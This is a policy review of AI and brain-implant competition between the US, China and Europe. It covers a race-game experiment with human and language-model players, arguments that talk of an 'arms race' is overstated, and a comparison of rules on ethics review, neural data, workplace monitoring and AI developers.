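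A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

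Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk, and only if that player won. The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for their group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

The payoffs in a nine-round game, the expected length, show why playing unsafe is tempting. Two players who always play safe get 59 units each. Two who always play unsafe can expect about 27 each if the maximum risk is 60%, and about 7 each if it is 90%. But a player who plays unsafe just once against someone who always plays safe wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 units, even if the maximum risk is 90%.

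The game is based on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers copy whichever strategies earn the most. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the final prize far outweighs everything else, the developers as a group do better by playing safe once the risk of a personal setback exceeds 33%. But unsafe play keeps spreading until the risk reaches about 78%, so between those levels developers end up playing unsafe even though this leaves all of them worse off.

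Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose the unsafe option 56% of the time.

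The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members played unsafe more often, at 64%. This suggests that people respond to large differences in risk. But the groups also differed in nationality, with about 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

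The remaining findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data. The clearest is that players copied each other. In the simpler analyses, a player's odds of playing unsafe more than doubled if their opponent had just done so. This fits the race-pressure argument well but does not prove that the opponent's choice caused the response.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe than players who were ahead, but only if both had played safe in the previous round. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). A simpler analysis pointed weakly in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore supports the idea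 that corner-cutting spreads from one player to another much better than the idea that falling behind causes it.

Every participant in the experiment had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment cannot show whether competition lowered safety, or by how much.

### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same game with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human rate of 56%, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

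The models also differed in how they responded to their position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the researchers told it that it was a bold risk-taker, it instead played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Without that instruction, GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

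Some models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling the same game as a different story, with code letters in place of "safe" and "unsafe", changed its choices by up to 34 percentage points. These results are useful to anyone who plans to let language models make such decisions, but they are little evidence of what people would do, and even less of what governments would do.

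### When the harm falls on research subjects

In Armstrong's model, a disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero. Bova and colleagues point out that this assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. That may be true of an AI weapon that starts a war by mistake, but it isn't true of a brain implant that causes a haemorrhage. The patient suffers and the developer may lose money or permission to continue, while a foreign competitor loses nothing.

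Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but their payoffs are easy to adapt. Suppose that if subjects are harmed, the winner loses part of its prize through lawsuits and suspended trials, and the loser loses nothing. With the lead still at 0.2 and the enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.7 if the winner would lose its whole prize. The laggard no longer suffers from the leader's accidents, so it minds losing less and is less willing to cut corners. But if the winner would lose less than half of its prize, the laggard would rather win with no precautions than lose the race. The leader's safety is then limited to 0.2, the size of its lead.

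So unshared harm can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how bad an injury is for the developer compared with losing. A government has some control over this because its courts and regulators can make injuries expensive without any other country's agreement. That is much harder to do for disasters that cross borders. A strict government might still lose to a lax one, but it would not necessarily lower its own standards to match. With the same numbers, a leader that would forfeit its whole prize for harming someone expects 0.2 from matching a rival that takes no precautions and 0.5 from letting that rival win. An injury in a secret military laboratory, however, might have little consequence for the state, because nobody can sue and no newspaper finds out.

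Stafford and colleagues also studied a version of their race in which an accident mainly harms the state that deployed the technology. Their example is the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil. In this version, hostile and capable laggards still gambled, and small improvements in safety could still encourage riskier behaviour, but the leader no longer had a reason to rush to prevent a disaster caused by its rival. This version assumes that the state counts the harm as its own loss, but a government may care less about volunteers in an implant trial than an air force does about the pilots it needs.

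The hopeful result about very dangerous technologies does not hold when the danger falls mainly on patients. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would end their own profits. An operation can be very dangerous for patients but hardly threaten the developer's income, and the developer would then behave as if the risk were low. Inspectors who reported each developer's shortcuts to its rival would not help, because neither developer would want restraint in the first place. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they took wider social losses into account. Liability law is one way to make them do so.

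A developer with no rival would also hurry, since faster progress is profitable in itself. So evidence that a company or an army mistreated its research subjects does not by itself show that competition was to blame.

Han and colleagues' results apply whether a setback hurts only the careless developer or is shared among the racers. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so their conclusion that unsafe development is best for everyone at low levels of risk leaves out patients. Including patients' injuries could reverse that conclusion, even if the developers behaved the same way.

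The risk of a scandal could give competing companies in one country a common interest in avoiding accidents. Bova and colleagues mention that a disaster might hit all AI firms equally if it led to a complete ban. A death in an implant trial might also lead a regulator to suspend the whole field. This common interest would be much weaker between countries, because the American regulator cannot stop a trial in Shanghai.

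The same distinction matters within AI. The models of shared disaster fit uncontrolled AI systems and accidental wars much better than they fit surveillance. A government that uses AI to watch its population harms people who have no part in the race, so these models do not explain why it would hold back.

### From players to governments

Participants in the online experiment had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake. They answered to nobody and could not make agreements. Governments have laws, voters, advisers and allies, which could make them either more careful or more reckless than the participants were. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real races are longer and involve more competitors, regulation and concern for reputation.

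The experiment can show that people copy a rival's shortcuts even when they have no history of hostility with the rival and nothing to fear except losing. This makes the race-pressure argument more plausible, because the pattern does not require unusually aggressive leaders. The experiment cannot show how often governments behave this way.

The experiment also did not test whether people would endanger someone else. Players who made unsafe choices risked only their own winnings, and some might have refused if a third person had stood to lose. An experiment in which each unsafe choice took money from a bystander would be a better guide to brain research.

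The players also saw exactly what their opponent had done in the previous round, whereas governments usually have to rely on intelligence reports, press coverage and their rivals' boasts.

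## The case that the race is overstated or misused

A government that learns about its rival from press coverage and boasts may believe in a race that isn't happening. People who say the race is overstated usually make one of three claims: that competition in AI is not a true arms race, that talking about a race helps to start one, or that deregulation would not help a country win. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. Nearly all of these writers discuss AI, and some of their points don't apply well to brain implants.

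### What counts as an arms race

Scholars of war define "arms race" more narrowly than politicians do. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, took his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Countries are in an arms race if their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time, and if military competition rather than domestic politics drives that growth. Their foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on each other, and their military capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%.

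Scharre thinks that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but that AI does not meet the spending condition. An outside estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spend far more, but mostly not on weapons.

Scharre's figure is a share of the budget, not a growth rate, so it doesn't apply Wallace's test directly, but it does show how far off the threshold was. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a year, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7%, and reaching 10% through AI alone would have required a fifteenfold increase. The result changes if AI spending is counted by itself. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from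 about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31% a year before adjusting for inflation. That is faster than anything in Wallace's range. An arms race needs two sides, however, and neither figure covers China.

Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond. Germany's interest in chemical weapons during the First World War, for example, came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Gas warfare increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either army a significant advantage. So the point about definitions does little to weaken the race-pressure argument, which requires only that rivals fear each other. Scharre also accepts part of the advantage argument's premise, calling it "undoubtedly true" that Russia and China care less about ethics and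 safety than the United States does, though he offers no evidence for this.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a May 2026 essay for Lawfare, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson object to both words in "arms race". The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but military AI has no such endpoint. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival or disabling its research for good. If officials have that in mind, Arbel and Tokson argue, they should say so and let the public debate it.

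### How talk of a race could start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the story of a race as a risk separate from those of an actual race. Suppose officials in one country sincerely believe they are in a race and say so. They spend more, restrict exports and hurry their testing. Their rival may have had no plans to race, but it takes the spending and restrictions as hostile. Its response then looks like proof that the officials were right.

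Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, took the argument further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He disputes the belief that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to use it to gain lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

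The evidence about China's public plans mostly supports him. Transformer, whose article draws on research co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most mental tasks. It focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious national AGI project would probably require. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no obvious public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

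China could still be racing for something else, or racing in secret. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and a prominent Chinese computer scientist calling AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. China's leaders clearly want to be ahead in AI. People who quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion as proof that China isn't competing overstate it, because it is about a narrower race.

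There is much less evidence that American talk of a race has changed what China does. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained about the plan's opening line, which announces a race for global dominance. The participant said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is what we would expect to hear if talk of a race were self-fulfilling, but it is only one person's remark.

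The effect on American officials is easier to see. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended that the United States try to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who called military AI a race and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth was openly accepting a less reliable system in exchange for speed. That trade-off is why Scharre advises governments not to describe AI as an arms race.

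Officials can cut corners without any foreign rival, though. Scharre's own example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

### Does a lead last?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether deregulation would help a country win the race, leaving aside whether the race is real. He criticizes a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country drops safety oversight to get ahead and writes the rules later from a position of strength. He rejects the three assumptions he says this policy depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first increases security on balance.

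Abiri's evidence against lasting leads comes from early comparisons of chatbots. On a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and, in 2024, more than ten times its private AI investment. Abiri attributes this to how easily AI knowledge spreads, because models get cheaper to run, many developers publish their models, and researchers change jobs.

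Arbel and Tokson add that a product can help rivals even if its maker keeps the method secret. OpenAI's release of its o1 model in September 2024 showed that a model could do much better if it reasoned longer before answering. Competitors then knew the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

But a leaderboard measures what users like, and they might rate two chatbots almost equally on everyday questions even if one is far better at breaking into an opponent's computers. Rivals also learn less from a model they never see, so unless spies steal it, a military system might keep its lead longer than a commercial one.

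Fast copying also complicates the arguments on both sides. If a country can catch up within months, it loses little by pausing for safety tests, which supports Abiri's argument. But the leader then has to keep moving quickly to stay ahead, as supporters of deregulation have long argued.

Leads in brain implants may last longer than leads in AI. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because those depend on factories and practical know-how. Implants depend on both, and on surgeons' experience. A rival could copy the decoding software fairly easily, but not the production line for electrodes.

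### Do rules slow developers down?

Abiri's case here is weaker, mainly because most of the evidence comes from other industries. He cites an analysis of 58 studies that he says shows environmental regulation consistently encourages innovation, and he credits California's zero-emission vehicle rules with helping to create Tesla. Those rules pushed the whole car industry towards electric vehicles, which made a company specialising in them more valuable. A rule that makes developers test whether a chatbot helps people build biological weapons creates no such market. Even if regulation makes an industry more inventive over twenty years, it could still delay a developer by several months, and Abiri measures the AI race in months.

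Abiri also points to Britain's financial regulator, which lets selected firms try out new products under supervision. These firms raised more money afterwards, but the regulator chose them, which may explain part of the difference. He also cites a survey in which investors wanted clearer regulation. He presents it as early data on AI rules, but it was about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

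Abiri's medical example is more useful, especially for brain implants, because it concerns the FDA. After Congress began reforming drug approval in 1992, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri takes this as evidence that a regulator with enough resources and fixed deadlines can be quick. It also shows that the earlier system was slow, so companies had reason to complain about delay.

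One of Abiri's examples weakens his argument. To show that China is no regulatory "wild west", he reports that the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. Six months is a long time if rivals can close most of a gap in thirteen. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and says that American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His conclusion that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one is reasonable, but it is much weaker than his claim that the trade-off between safety and innovation is "illusory".

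### Does coming first make a country safer?

For the last assumption, Abiri borrows three time horizons from the 2023 US Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In the near term, AI makes propaganda and cyberattacks cheaper. Within a few years, it could help more people make biological weapons. Later, governments might lose control of AGI. Abiri argues that deregulation removes the defences in each case, because labels showing where a video came from, checks on synthetic DNA orders, and tests before a model's release all depend on rules. If rivals soon copy whatever the leader builds, they also gain its dangerous capabilities.

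This is a good argument against dropping every safeguard, but few governments propose that. The American Action Plan combines deregulation with a new screening requirement for DNA orders, one of the defences that Abiri fears losing. He also says little about how much domestic rules can do against foreign models. An American law on labelling does not bind a Russian propaganda unit, and if capabilities spread as fast as he says, the unit will soon have a good model anyway. For the long term he relies partly on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written by forecasters, which can show how a race might go wrong but isn't evidence that one would.

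### Who gains from talk of a race

In 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its Action Plan, and several AI companies tied their requests to China. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri reports that in the same document OpenAI complained that state AI laws could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, in which OpenAI also used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright limits on training data. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

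Anthropic's submission was more mixed. The company wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful AI systems quickly.

Companies were making such arguments long before 2025. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* collects examples from 2017 onwards and describes how such arguments have been used against antitrust action, privacy law and rules on algorithms. The institute is a critic of the big technology companies, and its *US-China AI Race* identifies the industry and the American defence establishment as the loudest voices making these arguments. According to its *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the same argument has more recently been used to justify subsidies, direct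 investment and export controls.

Companies also use the race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China because it fears China will get ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the limits "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Each company's view of the race matches its business or its existing beliefs, and a government cannot tell from the race alone which company to follow.

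The companies could be right about China even though they profit from warning about it. Their interest matters most when listeners can't check the claim. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". That conclusion damages OpenAI's case more than its need for money does, because it concerns the claim itself.

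The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation that also supported think tanks close to the Biden administration's AI policy.

### The reply

People who believe in the race can point out that much of the rivalry is public. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States openly seeks dominance. Sceptics reply that Chinese developers raise far less money than American ones, but a competitor with less money may still be trying to win. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that success in AI can be measured in so many ways that a careful selection can support almost any story. Sceptics can make such a selection as easily as lobbyists can.

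A second reply is that even a short lead may be decisive. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, a few months' advantage could grow into one that no rival can match. Abiri concedes that deregulation might be rational if a single year of superiority were decisive. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would be, because the supply of chips and electricity would limit the leader's growth, and rivals would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves.

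Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a decisive lead more seriously, and think it makes racing more dangerous. The United States might lose. A rival that expected permanent defeat might attack first, or go to war over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. And whoever won might be unable to control what they had built. Rendall and colleagues therefore fear racing partly because a lead might last, whereas Abiri thinks racing is pointless because leads disappear. A government could not consistently accept both forecasts, but it could worry about war under either one, since a rival only has to believe that the lead would be decisive.

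A government that wrongly believes it is in a race may provoke one, but denying a race could also be a strategic mistake if the race is real and the government finds out too late to respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could spend part of it on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead, which gives his argument some support.

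Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan would need a lot of luck. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a war that did only tolerable damage. The United States would also have to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They propose instead that each country research how to keep AI under control and share its findings, even with its rival. They note that the United States, even during its arms race with the Soviet Union, gave the Soviets information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

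## Whether China's rules and practice are looser than America's and Europe's

*Paradigm Shift in Global Governance of Medical Brain-Computer Interface*, by three researchers at a Chinese university, compares the written rules for medical BCIs. It describes China as putting safety first, with rigorous and slow approvals, and the United States as flexible and market-minded. Even people who think the race is exaggerated tend to assume nearly the opposite, that China is the less scrupulous competitor. The researchers, Zhu, Zhao and Li, worry that Chinese procedures will hold the technology back. When their article appeared in November 2025, American experts were likewise complaining that the FDA was too slow. China approved Neuracle's implant four months later.

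| Item | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review of human studies | Committee at the institution; second expert review for many implant studies | Review board, but some privately funded studies escape federal rules | Ethics committee under national law |
| Permission to test a high-risk implant | National device regulator | FDA | National authority |
| Neural data | General privacy law; non-binding BCI guidelines | No general federal privacy law; five states had neural data laws by mid-2026 | General data-protection law |
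| Non-medical devices | Label must disclaim any medical purpose | FDA mostly leaves low-risk wellness products alone | Brain stimulators face medical-device rules |
| Monitoring at work and school | Non-binding call for strict control | California limits employers from 2027 | Ban on AI that infers emotions, with medical and safety exceptions |
| AI developers | Security assessment before many public launches | No general federal law; some state laws | Bans and duties on large models; delayed rules for high-risk uses |

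### Ethics review

China's main rules on ethics review are the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). Hospitals, universities and companies that do ethically sensitive research in medicine or AI must set up a committee of at least seven people, including outsiders and experts in ethics or law. A study needs approval from two-thirds of the members present.

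China also requires a second ethics review for clinical studies of invasive BCIs for neurological and mental illness. A government department appoints a panel of at least five experts from outside the original committee to check its decision. The original committee must then review the study at least every six months, rather than every twelve. Researchers can skip the panel if a regulator already checks ethics before approving the work, which may be true of many implant trials. Neither American federal rules nor EU law requires a second ethics review specifically for brain implants.

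Zhu and colleagues object that Chinese institutions review themselves, acting as both "players" and "referees". They also say the law provides no discipline for committees that misbehave. That is too harsh, since the 2023 measures provide for penalties against members who falsify documents or abuse their power, although they leave the size of the penalty to other laws.

Self-review is common in the United States too. Many review boards belong to the university or hospital doing the research, and others are companies that charge for reviews. In 2009 undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office sent a proposal for a fictitious trial of a surgical gel to three commercial boards, and one approved it while the other two refused.

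American rules also have a gap that China's written rules do not. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on human subjects, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and the FDA has its own rules for trials of products it regulates. If a company uses its own money to test whether a non-medical headset detects boredom, federal rules may not require an ethics review. The Chinese measures cover all research on human participants, whoever pays for it.

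### Permission to implant

China, America and Europe all require a company to get a regulator's permission before it tests a penetrating implant in people. China puts such implants in its highest-risk class of device and allows only top-grade hospitals to run the trials. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission also asks researchers for safety and efficacy results from large animals before they try a device on people. It tells doctors to watch for long-term harm and to decide after the study whether to remove the implant.

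The FDA decides whether an American trial of an implant can start. Its Breakthrough Devices Program gives companies more meetings with senior reviewers. Platt (2026) points out in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* that this does not lower the standard of evidence. Another American route does lower it, by letting a company sell a device for a rare condition without proving in clinical trials that it works.

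Europe is in some ways less cautious about medical devices than its reputation suggests. Private organisations called notified bodies, which manufacturers pay, certify high-risk devices for sale. Zhu and colleagues note that European manufacturers must show that a device is safe and performs as intended, whereas American companies must usually also show that it is effective.

China added more rules in May 2026 with the State Council's Order 818, the *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025). Researchers may not obtain consent by deception, coercion or undue inducement, and may not charge volunteers. If a volunteer is injured, the sponsor must pay for treatment, or the hospital must if it was at fault. American federal rules require researchers to tell volunteers in risky studies whether compensation is available, but not to provide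 any. Order 818 is looser about permission. After its own committees approve a study, a hospital has five working days to notify the health ministry, which then evaluates the study.

It is unclear how much of this applies to brain implants. The order covers techniques that work at the level of cells or molecules, and the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun's *Regulatory Compliance* describes it as a law on cell and gene therapies. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) lists BCIs among the technologies in the draft implementing rules, but adds that the draft excludes medical devices. The article itself reports that the draft would close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatment, so the government knew that patients had been paying for it.

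### Neural data

Zhu and colleagues agree with the staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology that China has no law specific to neural data. The 2024 guidelines cover such data but are not binding. They classify it as private. Under them, an ethics committee must approve what researchers collect and who can see it, and participants must consent in writing and can withdraw at any time.

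Binding protection comes from the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. The law doesn't mention neural data, but Zhu and colleagues think its rules on sensitive information may apply. If they do, a company would need a specific purpose, a real need for the data and the person's separate consent. It would have to ask again before using the data for something else, such as training a different product. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns the law's principles on sensitive information into practical requirements, though Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025) describes it as recommended rather than mandatory.

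The United States has no federal counterpart to that law. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, generally does not apply to neural data, according to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*. It binds hospitals, insurers and similar organisations, so a firm selling headbands to the public usually falls outside it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive practices only case by case, according to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. Three Democratic senators proposed the MIND Act (*Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*), which would order the FTC to study the subject but, according to Platt, would not set rules.

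Some states have gone further. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counts five with neural data laws: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. California's passed without a single vote against it, according to Collins (2026), in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*. The laws differ in ways that matter to anyone wearing a device:

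- Connecticut protects only data from the central nervous system, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* explains, so it may not cover a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm.
- Colorado's definition covers data that companies use, or intend to use, to identify people. A firm that only wants to know whether its customers are bored could argue that the law does not apply.
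- Montana requires express consent for collection, marketing and research. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) considers its framework the most extensive.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention neural data either. It gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data that identifies a person. These categories cover most medical recordings, but Zhu and colleagues warn that some data from consumer headsets may fall into neither.

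So the Commission's staff are right about China, but the same is true of American federal law and of the EU's main privacy law. An American headband company faces weaker privacy rules than a Chinese one, unless its customers live in a state with strong privacy laws of its own. If lax neural data rules give a country an advantage, the United States already has much of that advantage.

People in China have less protection than Europeans when their own government wants the data. China's privacy law applies to state bodies, but it lets them process personal information to carry out their legal duties, and they need not tell people if doing so would obstruct those duties. The GDPR has an exemption too, for national security. But Europeans can challenge their governments in independent courts, and they sometimes win. In 2014, for example, the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms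 companies keep everyone's call records. A Chinese citizen who thought the police had misused a brain recording would have much less chance of winning.

### Headsets outside medicine

At the showroom of BrainCo, a firm in Hangzhou, a reporter whose article appeared in Hindustan Times put on a mask that sent small electric currents into his frontal lobe, supposedly to relax him. The EU applies medical-device law to devices that stimulate the brain through the skull, even if the maker claims no medical benefit, and since 2022 has placed them in its highest risk class. In the United States, whether the FDA regulates such a device depends largely on what the company says it is for, which Zhu and colleagues call a loophole.

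China has a similar one. In June 2026 its device regulator published principles for BCI products, according to *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices* (Wang, 2026). If a product is not regulated as a medical device, the maker must state that it is "not for medical purposes" and cannot claim that it improves the nervous system. This rule should stop some false advertising, but it does not test whether the product is safe.

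The 2024 guidelines are more cautious about enhancement. They allow research on improving healthy people's abilities "to a certain extent", and define such research as using only non-invasive devices. Under the guidelines, researchers should avoid work that could cause addiction or blur a person's sense of self. It is unclear how seriously laboratories take this. CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research”* finds that Chinese researchers and their funders also see cognitive augmentation as a primary goal.

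### Monitoring workers and pupils

The most familiar stories about Chinese neurotechnology are about people who were told to wear it. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) repeats reports that a Chinese power company sent workers home, or took them off critical posts, when sensors in their hats gave a warning. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, has described similar caps on factory floors, trains and construction sites. Neither account gives the number of workers or explains whether they could refuse.

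In 2019 a primary school in Zhejiang province also put BrainCo headbands on its pupils. A light on the forehead changed colour with the child's supposed level of attention, and teachers received attention scores. After video of the classroom spread online and people objected, the local education authority made the school stop. Chinese public opinion can therefore restrain this kind of monitoring, at least when it happens in a school and the footage becomes public.

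American employers have experimented with brain sensors too. Emotiv, a San Francisco company that makes earbuds with brain sensors, told CalMatters that the software firm SAP used its technology to personalise training and that Dell used brain data to schedule breaks. The property company JLL used it to study office layouts. Emotiv described these uses as experiments and said it opposed covert or coercive surveillance. Trucking and mining companies are potential customers for SmartCap, a headband that measures alertness.

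California's legislators dropped neural data from a workplace bill in 2025 to win enough votes, then passed a separate law the next year. From January 2027, that law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer emotions. It exempts tools that ensure safety, and the maximum penalty is $500 per violation, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The EU's AI Act has imposed a broader ban since February 2025. It forbids AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and its maximum fines are far higher.

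The EU's AI Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion, and California exempts safety uses. A brain-monitoring cap that warns train drivers when they are falling asleep, the use for which China is most often criticized, could therefore be legal in China, the EU and California. American and European employers would find it harder to justify a cap that scored office workers on their enthusiasm. China addresses that kind of use mainly through non-binding guidelines, which recommend strict regulation of brain-computer interfaces in education and employment.

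### Duties on AI developers

China regulated chatbots before the United States or Europe. Its measures of August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for stronger ethical rules and risk monitoring for AI but adds few specific duties. The 2023 ethics measures also require the second expert review for algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and for highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health.

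Much of this strictness serves censorship. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, though such models could be dangerous.

The AI Act deals with that kind of danger more directly. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Platt thinks the Act's detailed rules for high-risk uses cover much of what BCIs do, including interpreting brain signals in real time. But the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone these rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

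The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, and the September 2026 accord between AI companies and President Trump is largely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. China therefore has the most demanding checks for companies launching chatbots, while Europe has the clearest legal duties for companies training very powerful models.

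These duties do little to limit a government's own use of AI. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have run a system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out people for investigation, most of them Muslims. Nothing in Europe or the United States matches its scale, but agencies there have done serious harm with cruder tools. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm in a fraud crackdown that wrongly accused thousands of parents. In 2020 Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a false facial-recognition match.

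### He Jiankui and the law on edited embryos

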